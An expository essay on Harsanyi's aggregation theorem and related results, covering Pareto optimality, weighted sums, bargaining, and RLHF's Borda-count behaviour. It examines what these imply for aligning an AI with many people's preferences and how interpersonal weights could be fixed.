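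A commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the suggestion that a coin flip decide which party's utility function the AI will have. The AI is then VNM-rational from the moment it starts, and before the flip each party had a 50% chance of getting its own utility function. An objector answered that the parties have to choose the odds themselves, and that if they need a coin flip to carry out their joint preferences, those preferences were never VNM-rational. The objection seems right, though it may not bother someone who only wants the parties to agree to the project.

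Someone also asked about parliamentary models, in which delegates for each person or each moral theory bargain and vote on what to do. The best guess in the thread was that a parliament would not be VNM-rational and might not even choose consistently between the same two options. Any single Pareto optimal choice it made would still maximize some weighted sum of utilities (leaving lotteries aside). But one commenter wrote that we learn little about the parliament from this, just as we learn little about a computation that outputs a whole number greater than 1 from knowing that we could have got the same number by multiplying primes.

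### Arrow's theorem and Yudkowsky's question

Two months later an anonymous post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), argued from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem instead. The theorem shows that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions and always produce a transitive ranking. One of the conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The post acknowledged that Arrow's theorem concerns ordinal preferences, but cited a 1977 result by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that extends it to cardinal ones, and concluded that this was a problem for CEV.

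The most popular reply, from Qiaochu_Yuan, began by saying that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant than Arrow's. Qiaochu_Yuan and another user, Nisan, then worked out which of Kalai and Schmeidler's conditions a sum of utilities fails. Under those conditions, a person's utilities are meaningful only up to a positive affine transformation, so before adding them we have to put everybody on a common scale by some rule, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. The result then depends on which options are on the list. In the earlier example of Ruth and Sam, who had a park, a library and a pool to choose from, the library beat the park by 1.2 to 1. If we remove the pool and rescale, Ruth's utilities become 1 for the park and 0 for the library, Sam's become the reverse, and the two buildings tie, although neither resident has changed their mind.

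The problem disappears if we fix the scales in advance and keep them the same when the list changes, though somebody still has to choose them. Harsanyi's theorem lets us fix the scales this way because it takes people's preferences as given and doesn't require a rule that works for every possible set of preferences.

Yudkowsky asked in the thread what would go wrong if everyone had a utility function and we just added them up, ignoring scaling, and why he should care. He said this was his standard first question about any theorem of this kind. So by 2013 Yudkowsky, who wrote CEV, was treating a sum as the default that others had to argue against, but he didn't derive it from Harsanyi. He referred to Armstrong's theorems about the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto optimal options) and said he wasn't sure he accepted them at face value on a moral level.

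Yudkowsky's doubt came from imagining a bargain with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only paperclips. He would want to refuse a trade that gave the maximizer a whole star's worth of paperclips for each small happy creature he gained, even if it made both sides better off. He suggested that a fair scale might count equal amounts of matter affected, or that the parties could bid in an auction where everyone has the same amount of money. AlexMennen asked how any of this was incompatible with a weighted sum that gives the paperclip maximizer a tiny weight, or none. As far as the ranking of outcomes goes, it is compatible, because Yudkowsky was objecting to a choice of weights.

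Other users answered his question more directly. One, gwern, wrote that if nobody controls the scaling, people have a large incentive to become utility monsters, much as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Qiaochu_Yuan proposed gathering a group of people, brainwashing them into whatever values one likes, and then turning them into utility monsters. Qiaochu_Yuan also warned against taking theorems in general too seriously, because they often stop holding when their assumptions are relaxed even slightly.

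### Researchers and effective altruists

Critch and Russell later cited the theorem in a research paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They consider an agent that makes decisions for two or more principals, the people whose goals it serves. They credit Harsanyi with the claim that a Pareto-optimal policy for such an agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities, then show that this fails when the principals have different beliefs.

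They attribute to Harsanyi a slightly different result from the one he proved in 1955. He assumed that the group is VNM-rational and respects unanimity, while they assume that no available policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, which is closer to Armstrong's starting point. The two results lead to similar formulas, and writers on AI often attribute both to Harsanyi. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then explained the theorem to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), again with the qualification about beliefs.

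On LessWrong, people kept citing AlexMennen's post for years. Abram Demski linked to it in *Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations* (2018), a post about the foundations of rational choice. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, states the theorem and says it means that "the only sane way" to aggregate utility functions is to give everyone an importance weight and add. This claim is stronger than the theorem. Harsanyi assumes the independence axiom, so his premises don't establish that an AI that respects unanimity but violates independence is insane, though it may have something wrong with it. Diffractor is more careful about the converse, and explains that one can work backwards from a Pareto optimal outcome to find how much each person must have mattered. On that reading, the weights describe a bargain after the fact, so they aren't available in advance to someone who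 still has to decide what the AI should do.

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to do the most good, used the theorem mainly for ethics. The 2020 post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* presented it as a simple proof of utilitarianism, using the example of friends choosing a restaurant. A commenter raised Sen's objection by quoting a summary according to which Harsanyi has done nothing to connect VNM utility with well-being.

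Holden Karnofsky wants an approach to ethics based as far as possible on what benefits others. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* (2022), he argues that this leads to systems with a utilitarian flavor. He says his arguments mostly derive from those Harsanyi made in 1955. The implications he lists include that there may be a strong case for putting animal welfare ahead of human welfare, and that the best thing anyone can do may be to maximize the total number of people who ever live.

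Neither implication follows from the theorem alone. The theorem applies to any given list of individuals, so it doesn't determine whether chickens belong on the list. It also assumes a fixed population, so it can't settle whether adding people is good. Both conclusions need further premises, which most people who reject the conclusions would want to dispute.

In the forum comments, Johannes Treutlein wrote that the theorem greatly restricts how we may combine utilities but does not specify which weights to use, and that calling for equal weights doesn't help until we choose a way to normalize people's utility functions. Jake Nebel pointed to Broome's view that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit. If so, we don't need to compare benefits between people before choosing the weights.

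### A critique of preference aggregation

The fullest attack on this way of thinking in the alignment literature comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four theses, which they think most work on alignment assumes in part:

- People act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and we should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
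- Aligning an AI with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences.
- Aligning an AI with many people means having it satisfy their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for the last thesis. They reject the first two theses, which are close to the theorem's premises about individuals and about the group.

They dispute the premise about individuals, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, and that some values may be incommensurable, so that a person has no settled rate at which to trade one for another. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may not prefer either one to the other, even if the music career then pays slightly more. A person who was exactly indifferent would choose the music career once it paid more. Such preferences violate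 completeness, so no single utility function can represent them. A defender of CEV can answer, as one of AlexMennen's readers did, that the AI would first extrapolate people's wishes into something rational. But the AI would then be summing the utilities of idealized people, and it is an open question whether reflection would make anyone's values commensurable.

They dispute the premise about the AI. They argue that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a task.

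They have further objections to aggregation itself. The preferences designers can elicit may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. Optimizing an aggregate is computationally intractable, and it gives people a reason to misreport what they want. Designers also mix up different kinds of judgement. A rater asked which of two answers is less harmful judges only harm and may well prefer the other answer overall, but developers treat the rating as an overall preference.

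They propose many AI systems instead of one powerful AI aligned with the preferences of humanity as a whole. Each system would follow norms suited to its role, and the people affected would negotiate those norms. This avoids Harsanyi's conclusion because no single system would have to rank all options for everyone, so there would be no group ranking for the theorem to constrain.

How well this works depends on the negotiations. People who bargain over the norms for a medical assistant will disagree, so they will need a way to decide, such as a vote, a right of veto, or a compromise that nobody can reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer approaches based on agreement because these respect people as separate individuals. But if the resulting norms are worse for everyone than some available alternative, the participants will have the same complaint that AlexMennen made about AIs that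 don't maximize a sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and do not claim that any of them is decisive.

### What pooled ratings add up to

Developers already combine the preferences of many people, usually without an argument for the way they do it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, to all of these choices at once. They then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The standard formula for the fit makes the probability that a rater picks answer a over answer b equal to

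1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the reward. This treats the raters as one slightly erratic person. When they really disagree, the fit has to average over the disagreement somehow, and in 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the result orders answers by a Borda count.

A Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. The reward model ranks answers in the same way if every pair of answers comes up equally often. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. An answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank answers by their actual wins against all rivals, which is their Borda count.

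This can differ a great deal from a sum of utilities. Suppose five residents rate three plans for a town's vacant plot, and suppose that their scales are comparable:

| | Each of three residents | Each of two residents | Sum of utilities | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Library | 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three residents slightly prefer the park to the library, and two much prefer the library. The library has a much larger sum of utilities, but the park wins the Borda count, which doesn't measure how strong a preference is.

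The result of a Borda count also depends on which other options are listed. Suppose a playground replaces the pool, and the three residents like it least while the other two rank it between the library and the park. The park now has 6 points and the library 7, so the library wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. Similarly, how a language model ranks two answers can depend on which other answers the developers showed the raters.

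A model that maximizes expected reward is VNM-rational, whatever the reward is. If the raters are also VNM-rational and the reward is not a weighted sum of their utilities, then by Harsanyi's theorem the model must violate Pareto indifference: for some pair of gambles, every rater is indifferent between the two, but the model ranks one above the other.

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so their choices partly reflect how strong their preferences are. If each rater follows the formula above, with their own utilities in place of r, they choose almost at random between answers they find nearly equal. Someone whose utilities differ by 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 10 picks it more than 99.99% of the time. The second person's preference is ten times as strong, but they pick the better answer at a rate only about twice as far above 50%.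 When all the differences are small, the probability rises almost in proportion to the difference, so the ranking comes close to a plain sum of utilities. How consistently each person chooses then sets the scale of their utilities, so a decisive rater counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared the best average utility that any model could give its users with what each training method delivers in the worst case. The standard methods can do about twice as badly as Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, and under some conditions they do far worse than that. Gölz and colleagues treat satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement for any method. This amounts to summing utilities with equal weights, but they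 adopt it as their standard without deriving it from Harsanyi's theorem.

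## Does avoiding Pareto-inferior outcomes require maximizing one fixed weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is VNM-rational, so anyone who rejects that premise can also reject the weighted sum. Rationalist writers often used this theorem alongside a second one that doesn't need that premise. The second theorem is about policies. A policy is a plan for what an AI will do in every situation it might meet. If the AI can choose between policies at random, then every Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with no negative weights.

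Unlike Harsanyi's result, which describes how a group must rank all lotteries, the second result describes only the policy the group adopts. The group may have reached that policy by bargaining or voting, and it need not rank the policies it rejected.

### The separating line

Every policy gives Ruth some expected utility x and Sam some expected utility y, so we can draw it as the point (x, y) on a graph. If the AI can toss a fair coin before it starts and follow one policy on heads and another on tails, it can also reach the point halfway between the two policies' points. With a biased coin, it can reach any other point on the line segment between them. The set of reachable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

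Now let P be the point of a Pareto optimal policy. Any point above and to the right of P would be better for both people, so none of those points is reachable. They form a quadrant with P at its corner. The quadrant and the reachable set are both convex and do not overlap, and we can always draw a straight line between two such sets. The line must pass through P, which belongs to the reachable set and touches the quadrant. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. So its equation has the form

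w₁x + w₂y = c,

where neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, and every reachable point lies on the line or below it. No policy therefore has a higher value of w₁x + w₂y than P has. With more than two people, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent takes the place of the line.

In the town with the vacant plot, the park gives Ruth and Sam utilities of (1, 0), the library (0.6, 0.6) and the pool (0, 1). With weights of 3 for Ruth and 2 for Sam, the park and the library tie at 3 each. With weights of 2 and 3, the library and the pool tie. At any ratio between those two, the library has the highest weighted sum. A coin toss between the park and the library is also Pareto optimal, but it maximizes the weighted sum only when the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, and then it ties with the park and the library.

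The theorem fails if the AI cannot randomize. Suppose it must choose among (1, 0), (0, 1) and the earlier compromise Z, at (0.4, 0.4). Z is then Pareto optimal, but no sum with non-negative weights ranks it first. If the AI can toss a coin between the other two options, Z is no longer Pareto optimal, because the toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5.

Economics students learn the theorem together with its converse. *Lecture 15*, a set of university slides, starts from the converse, which says that an outcome is Pareto optimal if it maximizes a sum in which every weight is positive. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves the two-person case for AI policies, imagining two nations that must agree on what a jointly owned system will do. Critch points out that a policy that maximizes one nation's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal, though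 the second nation would be unlikely to agree to it.

### Armstrong's exchange rate

In a 2010 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong applied this reasoning to bargaining. Two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. A fourth option gives the first player an aircraft carrier and the second nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard bargaining rule, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have got. Here the first player gets a 50% chance of the carrier and the second gets a 50% chance of €3.

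Suppose the players must choose a rule before they know which of them will have the carrier option, and each is equally likely to have it. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each expects a quarter of a carrier and 75 cents. If they agree that whoever can have the carrier takes it, each expects half a carrier. Both prefer the second agreement if they value a quarter of a carrier at more than 75 cents.

Armstrong's general result covers any list of possible games, each with a known probability. The players choose a number μ, which sets how many units of the first player's utility count as equal to one unit of the second's. If they maximize U₁ + μU₂ in every game, no other plan is better for both of them. Conversely, any plan that is Pareto optimal across all the games maximizes U₁ + μU₂ in every game, for some fixed μ. The separating line through the plan's point gives a μ for which no plan has a higher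 overall total. If some game had an outcome with a higher U₁ + μU₂ than the plan's outcome, switching to it in that game alone would raise the overall total, which is impossible.

The result also holds when the players will face a series of games, provided the games are independent. It would fail if the prize in the first game were a left shoe and the prize in the second were the matching right shoe, because a player who had won the left shoe would value the right one more.

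The post ends by noting that this does not settle how to bargain. Each player wants a rate μ that favors them, so they have to bargain over it, but only once. They could use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or some common currency. Setting μ by maximizing another weighted sum would only move the argument to the weights in that sum. The players must also fix their utility scales before they agree on μ.

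One reader objected that once the players learn who has the carrier option, the other player has nothing to gain from the agreement and is bound only by a promise made before they knew. An AI that carries out the plan would avoid this problem, as long as the disappointed player cannot switch it off.

Armstrong had not found the result in the literature, but Myerson (1981) had proved something close to it three decades earlier, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. Myerson considered rules that select an outcome from whatever set of utilities is available. He proved that such a rule must maximize a weighted sum if its choices are Pareto optimal and a group gets the same expected utilities whether it applies the rule before or after it learns which problem it faces. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*,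 calls the second condition "time independence".

Myerson also studied a weaker condition, under which planning ahead may help people but never makes anyone worse off. Both utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules, which equalize people's gains, can satisfy this condition along with Pareto optimality and the requirement that removing unselected options leaves the selection unchanged. So the case for a sum is strongest if timing must make no difference at all, which is a stronger requirement than people need to avoid harming themselves by waiting.

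### One person with several values

Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* applies the same mathematics to a single person. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, people who satisfy certain axioms maximize the expected value of some utility function, but most people don't satisfy them. Someone might prefer being an astronaut to being a mermaid, a dinosaur to an astronaut, and a mermaid to a dinosaur. Any consistent ranking would override at least one of those preferences, so this person would need a reason to adopt such a ranking.

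Nisan treats each of a person's values like a separate member of a group. The values might include the person's own welfare, their family's welfare, the survival of civilization and the welfare of all mammals, each measured by a number. The person chooses among policies for the rest of their life. If their policy doesn't maximize any weighted sum of these numbers, another policy would give them more of everything on the list, in expectation.

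The reason is the same as in Armstrong's games. Suppose that someone pays €50 for a taxi to save an hour, and the next day queues for an hour to save €10. If they had done neither, they would have had just as much free time and €40 more. To avoid such losses, they need a single price at which they trade time for money. The title refers to this kind of exchange between values. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, Nisan's appendix, notes that the list of values must be finite and that a Pareto optimal policy may not exist. (If a policy can bring every value arbitrarily close to 1 but never all the way, there is always a better policy.)

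A commenter described a case where following this advice would be fatal. Someone needs both food and water, and survives about one day per unit of whichever they have less of. They can take 100 units of each, or toss a coin to get either 1,000 units of food or 1,000 of water. The toss gives them 500 expected units of each, five times as much as the safe option, but however it lands they die of hunger or thirst within about a day. Nisan replied that the theorem does not cover this person, who would not want to maximize expected food even if their supply of water were fixed. The reply is correct, but it means we cannot assume that someone is better off whenever they get more, on average, of each thing they care about. For groups, the corresponding assumption is the ex ante Pareto condition, which people who care about fairness may reject.

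### Weights that come after the choice

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about decision theory on LessWrong, argued in the comments that the theorem gives no one a reason to start maximizing a sum. For each set of options, some weights lead to the choice that a Pareto optimal procedure makes, but the same weights need not work for every set.

Nash bargaining shows the difference. It selects the point that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over having no agreement. Suppose Ruth and Sam get (0, 0) without an agreement. In one problem they can reach any point on or below the frontier x + y = 10, and in another they can reach any point on or below x + 10y = 10.

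| Frontier | Nash's choice | Product of gains | Weights that fit (Ruth : Sam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 10 | (5, 5) | 25 | 1 : 1 |
| x + 10y = 10 | (5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 : 10 |

Both choices are Pareto optimal, so each maximizes a weighted sum, but the weights must differ. If we applied the weights from the first problem to the second, Ruth would get 10 and Sam nothing.

Even within one problem, no weights single out Nash's choice. On the first frontier, x + y is 10 everywhere, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) score as well as Nash's (5, 5) under equal weights. Raising Ruth's weight slightly makes the sum highest at (10, 0), and raising Sam's makes it highest at (0, 10). The second frontier has the same problem, because x + 10y is 10 all along it. Weights select a unique point only where the frontier curves or has a corner.

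Critch notes this difficulty and adds that some of the tied points may be worse for one party than walking away. One possible remedy is to modify the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. Another is to add a rule for breaking ties, but then that rule, not the sum, determines how Ruth and Sam divide the 10. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, revisit Myerson's theorem for two people and characterize the rules that satisfy its conditions. Maximizing a fixed sum is not enough to meet those conditions, because the rule must also break ties consistently from one problem to another.

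Wei Dai then compared two ways of building an AI that does what Nash bargaining recommends. Designers could work out the bargain, calculate the weights that fit it, and build an AI that maximizes the resulting sum. Or they could program the AI to bargain on people's behalf and carry out the result. The first method requires finding the bargain before calculating the weights, so the sum seems unnecessary. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and that designers who have settled on a solution can use them if they want to. Wei Dai accepted that much. But AlexMennen and Nisan had wanted to show that an AI or a person *should* maximize a sum, which requires a reason to keep the same weights when the options change.

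### Judging rules before the choices are known

AlexMennen had suggested such a reason in the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. The proposal was to drop the premise that the group is VNM-rational and judge rules by what people can expect from them before they know which choices will arise. A rule would pass only if, whatever the probabilities of the choices, no other rule would be better for everyone in expectation.

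The example concerned maximin, which picks the option that is best for whoever gets least. Two people, x and y, have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The group has a 50% chance of facing a choice between A and B, and a 50% chance of facing a choice between B and C. Maximin selects B either way, so each person expects 1 unit. Maximizing the sum selects A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects half of 4, or 2 units, and both prefer this rule to maximin.

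Nash bargaining has the same weakness when people apply it to one problem at a time. If Ruth and Sam are equally likely to face either of the two problems in the previous table, Ruth can expect 5 and Sam 2.75. If they instead agree that Ruth will get 1 and Sam 9 in the first problem, and Ruth will get all 10 in the second, Ruth can expect 5.5 and Sam 4.5. Each gives way in the problem where they lose less relative to what the other gains. They missed this trade before because their exchange rate changed from one problem to the next.

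For two people, we can turn this into a proof of what AlexMennen suspected. The weight ratios that fit a rule's choice in any one problem form an interval, possibly a single point. If the intervals for two problems don't overlap, no ratio fits both choices, and by Armstrong's result Ruth and Sam can both gain by changing the rule whenever either problem might arise. If every two intervals overlap, some ratio lies in all of them. So a rule that makes a fixed choice in each problem and leaves no such gain available must maximize one fixed weighted sum.

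Wei Dai replied that a procedure need not make a fixed choice in each problem. Ruth and Sam can use Nash bargaining once, to choose a plan for both problems together. When the problems are equally likely, the largest product comes from giving Sam everything in the first and Ruth everything in the second, so that each expects 5. Any ratio of weights from 1 : 1 to 1 : 10 fits this plan. But if the first problem has a probability of 90%, only 1 : 1 fits the chosen plan, and if it has a probability of 1%, only 1 : 10 does. The plan is Pareto optimal in each case, though no single set of weights describes the procedure. Maximin can avoid Pareto-inferior outcomes in the same way. If x and y apply it to their expected utilities from whole plans, it selects A and then C, and gives each of them 2.

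Nisan thought that an agent that has one set of probabilities and can commit to a policy faces only one choice, so its weights would never have to change. Someone suggested that an agent unsure which set of probabilities to use could assign a probability to each set. That again leaves a single choice, but the agent still needs a way to make it, and it can use Nash bargaining as readily as any other method. In an addendum prompted by Wei Dai and others, Nisan also conceded that whether a policy is an improvement depends on the agent's beliefs, and that it is unclear whether to use current beliefs or earlier ones.

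The ability to commit matters more here than maximizing the sum. In the earlier example, the AI tossed a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and then switched to the compromise Z. If it had kept to the result, Ruth and Sam would each have expected 0.5. Tossing the coin and accepting the result maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so does giving Ruth the whole benefit without a toss.

### When people disagree about the facts

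So far Ruth and Sam have agreed about how likely each outcome is. Critch shows that if people disagree, avoiding Pareto-inferior outcomes can require an AI to change its weights as it learns. For example, suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an equal split would give each 20.

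No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can match this. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because splitting gives a total utility of 40, compared with 30 for giving one person the whole cake. It gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red only if her weight is at least twice Bob's, and with those weights it never gives Bob the whole cake when the cake looks green.

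The separating-line proof still works, because it uses each person's own expectation of a policy. The weights on whole policies stay fixed, but the weights used in later decisions can change with what the robot observes. By Critch's theorem, a Pareto optimal robot multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that person had given to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it to her, in effect settling a bet between them. When people share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the ratio of the weights never changes.

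### What the second theorem adds

A group that sees no reason to be VNM-rational may still object to a rule that leaves all its members worse off than they need to be. If the members agree about probabilities and can commit to a plan before they know which choices they will face, Armstrong's argument gives them a reason to use the same exchange rate between their utilities for every choice in the plan. Harsanyi's theorem has to assume that the group is VNM-rational to give them that reason. But Armstrong's argument constrains only the plan, not how they arrive at it, so it doesn't show that the AI has to work by maximizing a sum.

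The argument also doesn't determine which Pareto optimal plan to adopt, and a plan that falls just short of Pareto optimality can be much better than one that is Pareto optimal. A commenter on Nisan's post imagined ten values and three outcomes. A scores 100 on the first value and 0 on the rest, B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on the rest, and C scores 99.98 on the first and 45 on the rest. Only A and B are Pareto optimal, but almost anyone would take C over A. In Ruth and Sam's two equally likely problems, the Pareto optimal plans range from one that gives Ruth 10 and Sam nothing to one that gives Sam 5.5 and Ruth nothing, and each maximizes some weighted sum.

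## What fixes each person's weight?

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the choice of weights open. If a group's ranking satisfies his premises, it can be represented as a weighted sum of people's utilities. But any set of positive weights produces a ranking that satisfies those premises, and different weights can lead an AI to different choices.

### Two scales for the same preferences

Suppose the town can afford to plant trees on one street, either Ruth's or Sam's, and each of them cares only about their own.

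| | Trees on Ruth's street | Trees on Sam's street |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum after multiplying Sam's scale by 10 | 1 | 8 |

The designers gave a value of 1 to trees with a bench, which Sam likes even more than the trees alone. He is indifferent between the trees alone for certain and an 80% chance of the trees with the bench, so the trees alone are worth 0.8. If the designers had given the trees with the bench a value of 10, the trees alone would be worth 8, and Sam would accept the same gambles.

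The plain sum favors Ruth's street on the first pair of scales and Sam's on the second. An AI that follows either ranking is VNM-rational and never goes against a preference that Ruth and Sam share, so both rankings satisfy every premise. On the first pair of scales, Sam's street ranks higher whenever his weight is more than 1.25 times Ruth's.

Pareto indifference alone would also let the designers give Ruth all the weight and Sam none. A reader of *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* pointed out that the group could adopt any one member's utility function without violating the post's axioms. AlexMennen agreed, and replied that such a function is still a weighted sum, with every weight but one equal to zero. AlexMennen wrote that being a weighted sum is "not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations".

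### Why the proof cannot supply the weights

Harsanyi assumes that the group already has a ranking and derives the weights that describe it. But an AI's designers don't yet have a ranking, and they want weights so they can construct one.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example of Ann, Bob and the fruit shows where a weight comes from. Both people like bananas most and coconuts least, and each has a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Ann's weight is the moral value of an outcome in which she gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. We find it by asking what chance of bananas for both, with coconuts for both otherwise, would be exactly as good as that outcome.

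Someone who answers 50% has given Ann a weight of 0.5. Bob's weight must then also be 0.5, because the two weights add up to 1, the value of Ann and Bob both getting bananas. Someone who answers 70% has given Ann 0.7 and Bob 0.3. Both answers are consistent with expected utility theory and the Pareto condition, so the person answering needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then remove the weights from the formula. Since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can multiply all of Ann's utilities by 0.7 and all of Bob's by 0.3, and the same lopsided ranking becomes a sum with equal weights. We can do this to any sum with positive weights. So designers who say their AI will weigh everyone equally haven't ruled out any of these sums until they also say how they chose the scales.

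Harsanyi accepted this, writing that we cannot add different people's utilities unless they are all in the same units, and that we have to compare one person's gains with another's to find out whether they are. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that choice behavior is not enough to determine how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. Even if an AI could predict every gamble Ruth and Sam would accept, those predictions would not show whether trees matter more to her or to him.

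### Weighted utilitarianism

Greaves separates two complaints that critics of Harsanyi often conflate. The first is about whether VNM utility correctly measures the size of the differences between outcomes for a single person. The second is about several people, and it still applies even if Harsanyi is right about the first.

Suppose that well-being really is comparable between people, and that each person's VNM utility measures their well-being correctly apart from the choice of zero and unit. Write wᵢ for person i's well-being on the shared scale. Utilitarianism is then the claim that the goodness of an outcome is

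w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

and weighted utilitarianism is the claim that it is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

for some positive numbers a₁ to aₙ. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi's theorems support the second claim and not the first.

This is easy to miss because Harsanyi can correctly write the group's ranking as an unweighted sum of VNM utilities. Suppose a town counts each unit of Sam's well-being three times and each unit of Ruth's once. It would rather give Sam one unit than give Ruth two, which no utilitarian would accept. But the town satisfies all the theorem's premises, and if we choose a VNM scale for Sam on which his utility is three times his well-being, the bias is in the scale instead of the weights and the town's ranking is an unweighted sum.

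If well-being cannot be compared between people, utilitarianism has no definite meaning, because there is no total to maximize. Greaves observes that a version of the weighted view still makes sense. In this version, overall goodness rises in a straight line with each person's well-being, at a rate that may differ from person to person.

Greaves calls the criticism "well taken" but sets it aside, because her article defends Harsanyi against the other complaint, about a single person's scale. Weymark, one of the critics she is answering, had likewise described the theorems as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. So Harsanyi's leading defender and one of his leading critics agree on this point. People still disagree about how to choose the weights and whether anything makes one choice correct.

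### Harsanyi's answer: imagining another person's life

Harsanyi addressed the weights separately from the theorem, by arguing directly, without axioms, that comparisons between people have a factual basis. Mongin counts this as one of three main arguments for utilitarianism in Harsanyi's work.

In a passage from 1977 that Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*, Harsanyi wants to compare what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat. He asks how much he would enjoy the boat if he had taken up sailing as his friend has and suddenly had his friend's skill. He thus replaces a comparison between two people with a comparison between two lives that one person might lead.

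His encyclopedia entry gives a formula for this. Let A stand for a person's position, meaning the resources available to them, and R for the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes, which come from their genes, education and experience. Their utility is V(A, R), where V represents the laws of psychology and is therefore the same function for everyone. Ruth and Sam differ in R, but not in V. To compare what trees would do for them, we compare

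V(trees, Ruth) − V(no trees, Ruth) with V(trees, Sam) − V(no trees, Sam).

An observer can compare Ruth's gain from the trees with Sam's by using the kind of gamble that measures differences for a single person. In one gamble, the observer has an even chance of being Ruth with trees or Sam without them. In the other, the observer has an even chance of being Ruth without trees or Sam with them. If the observer prefers the first gamble, Ruth's gain is larger than Sam's, as measured by the observer's V. Varying the probabilities shows how much larger, which puts both residents on one scale.

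Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows V, so we have to use our own imperfect estimates. He expected significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultures. His hardest case was a group of people who claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art. An outsider who has tried and failed to understand the art may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. This did not trouble Harsanyi much, because he thought few moral and political decisions depend on such cases. His answer is reasonable for someone deciding whom to give a concert ticket, but it is less reassuring for the designers of an AI for all of humanity, who need a weight for everybody.

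A deeper difficulty is that more than one function could serve as V. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, explains that Harsanyi regarded comparisons as empirical statements resting on the a priori principle that the same function determines everybody's well-being from their social and biological characteristics. But if V is such a function, so is one that agrees with V except that it is ten times as large for anyone with Sam's characteristics. This second function also fits every choice that Ruth and Sam make about their own lives, so the principle and their choices together do not determine whose gain is larger. To settle that, we need either independent knowledge of psychology or an observer's preferences about which life to have.

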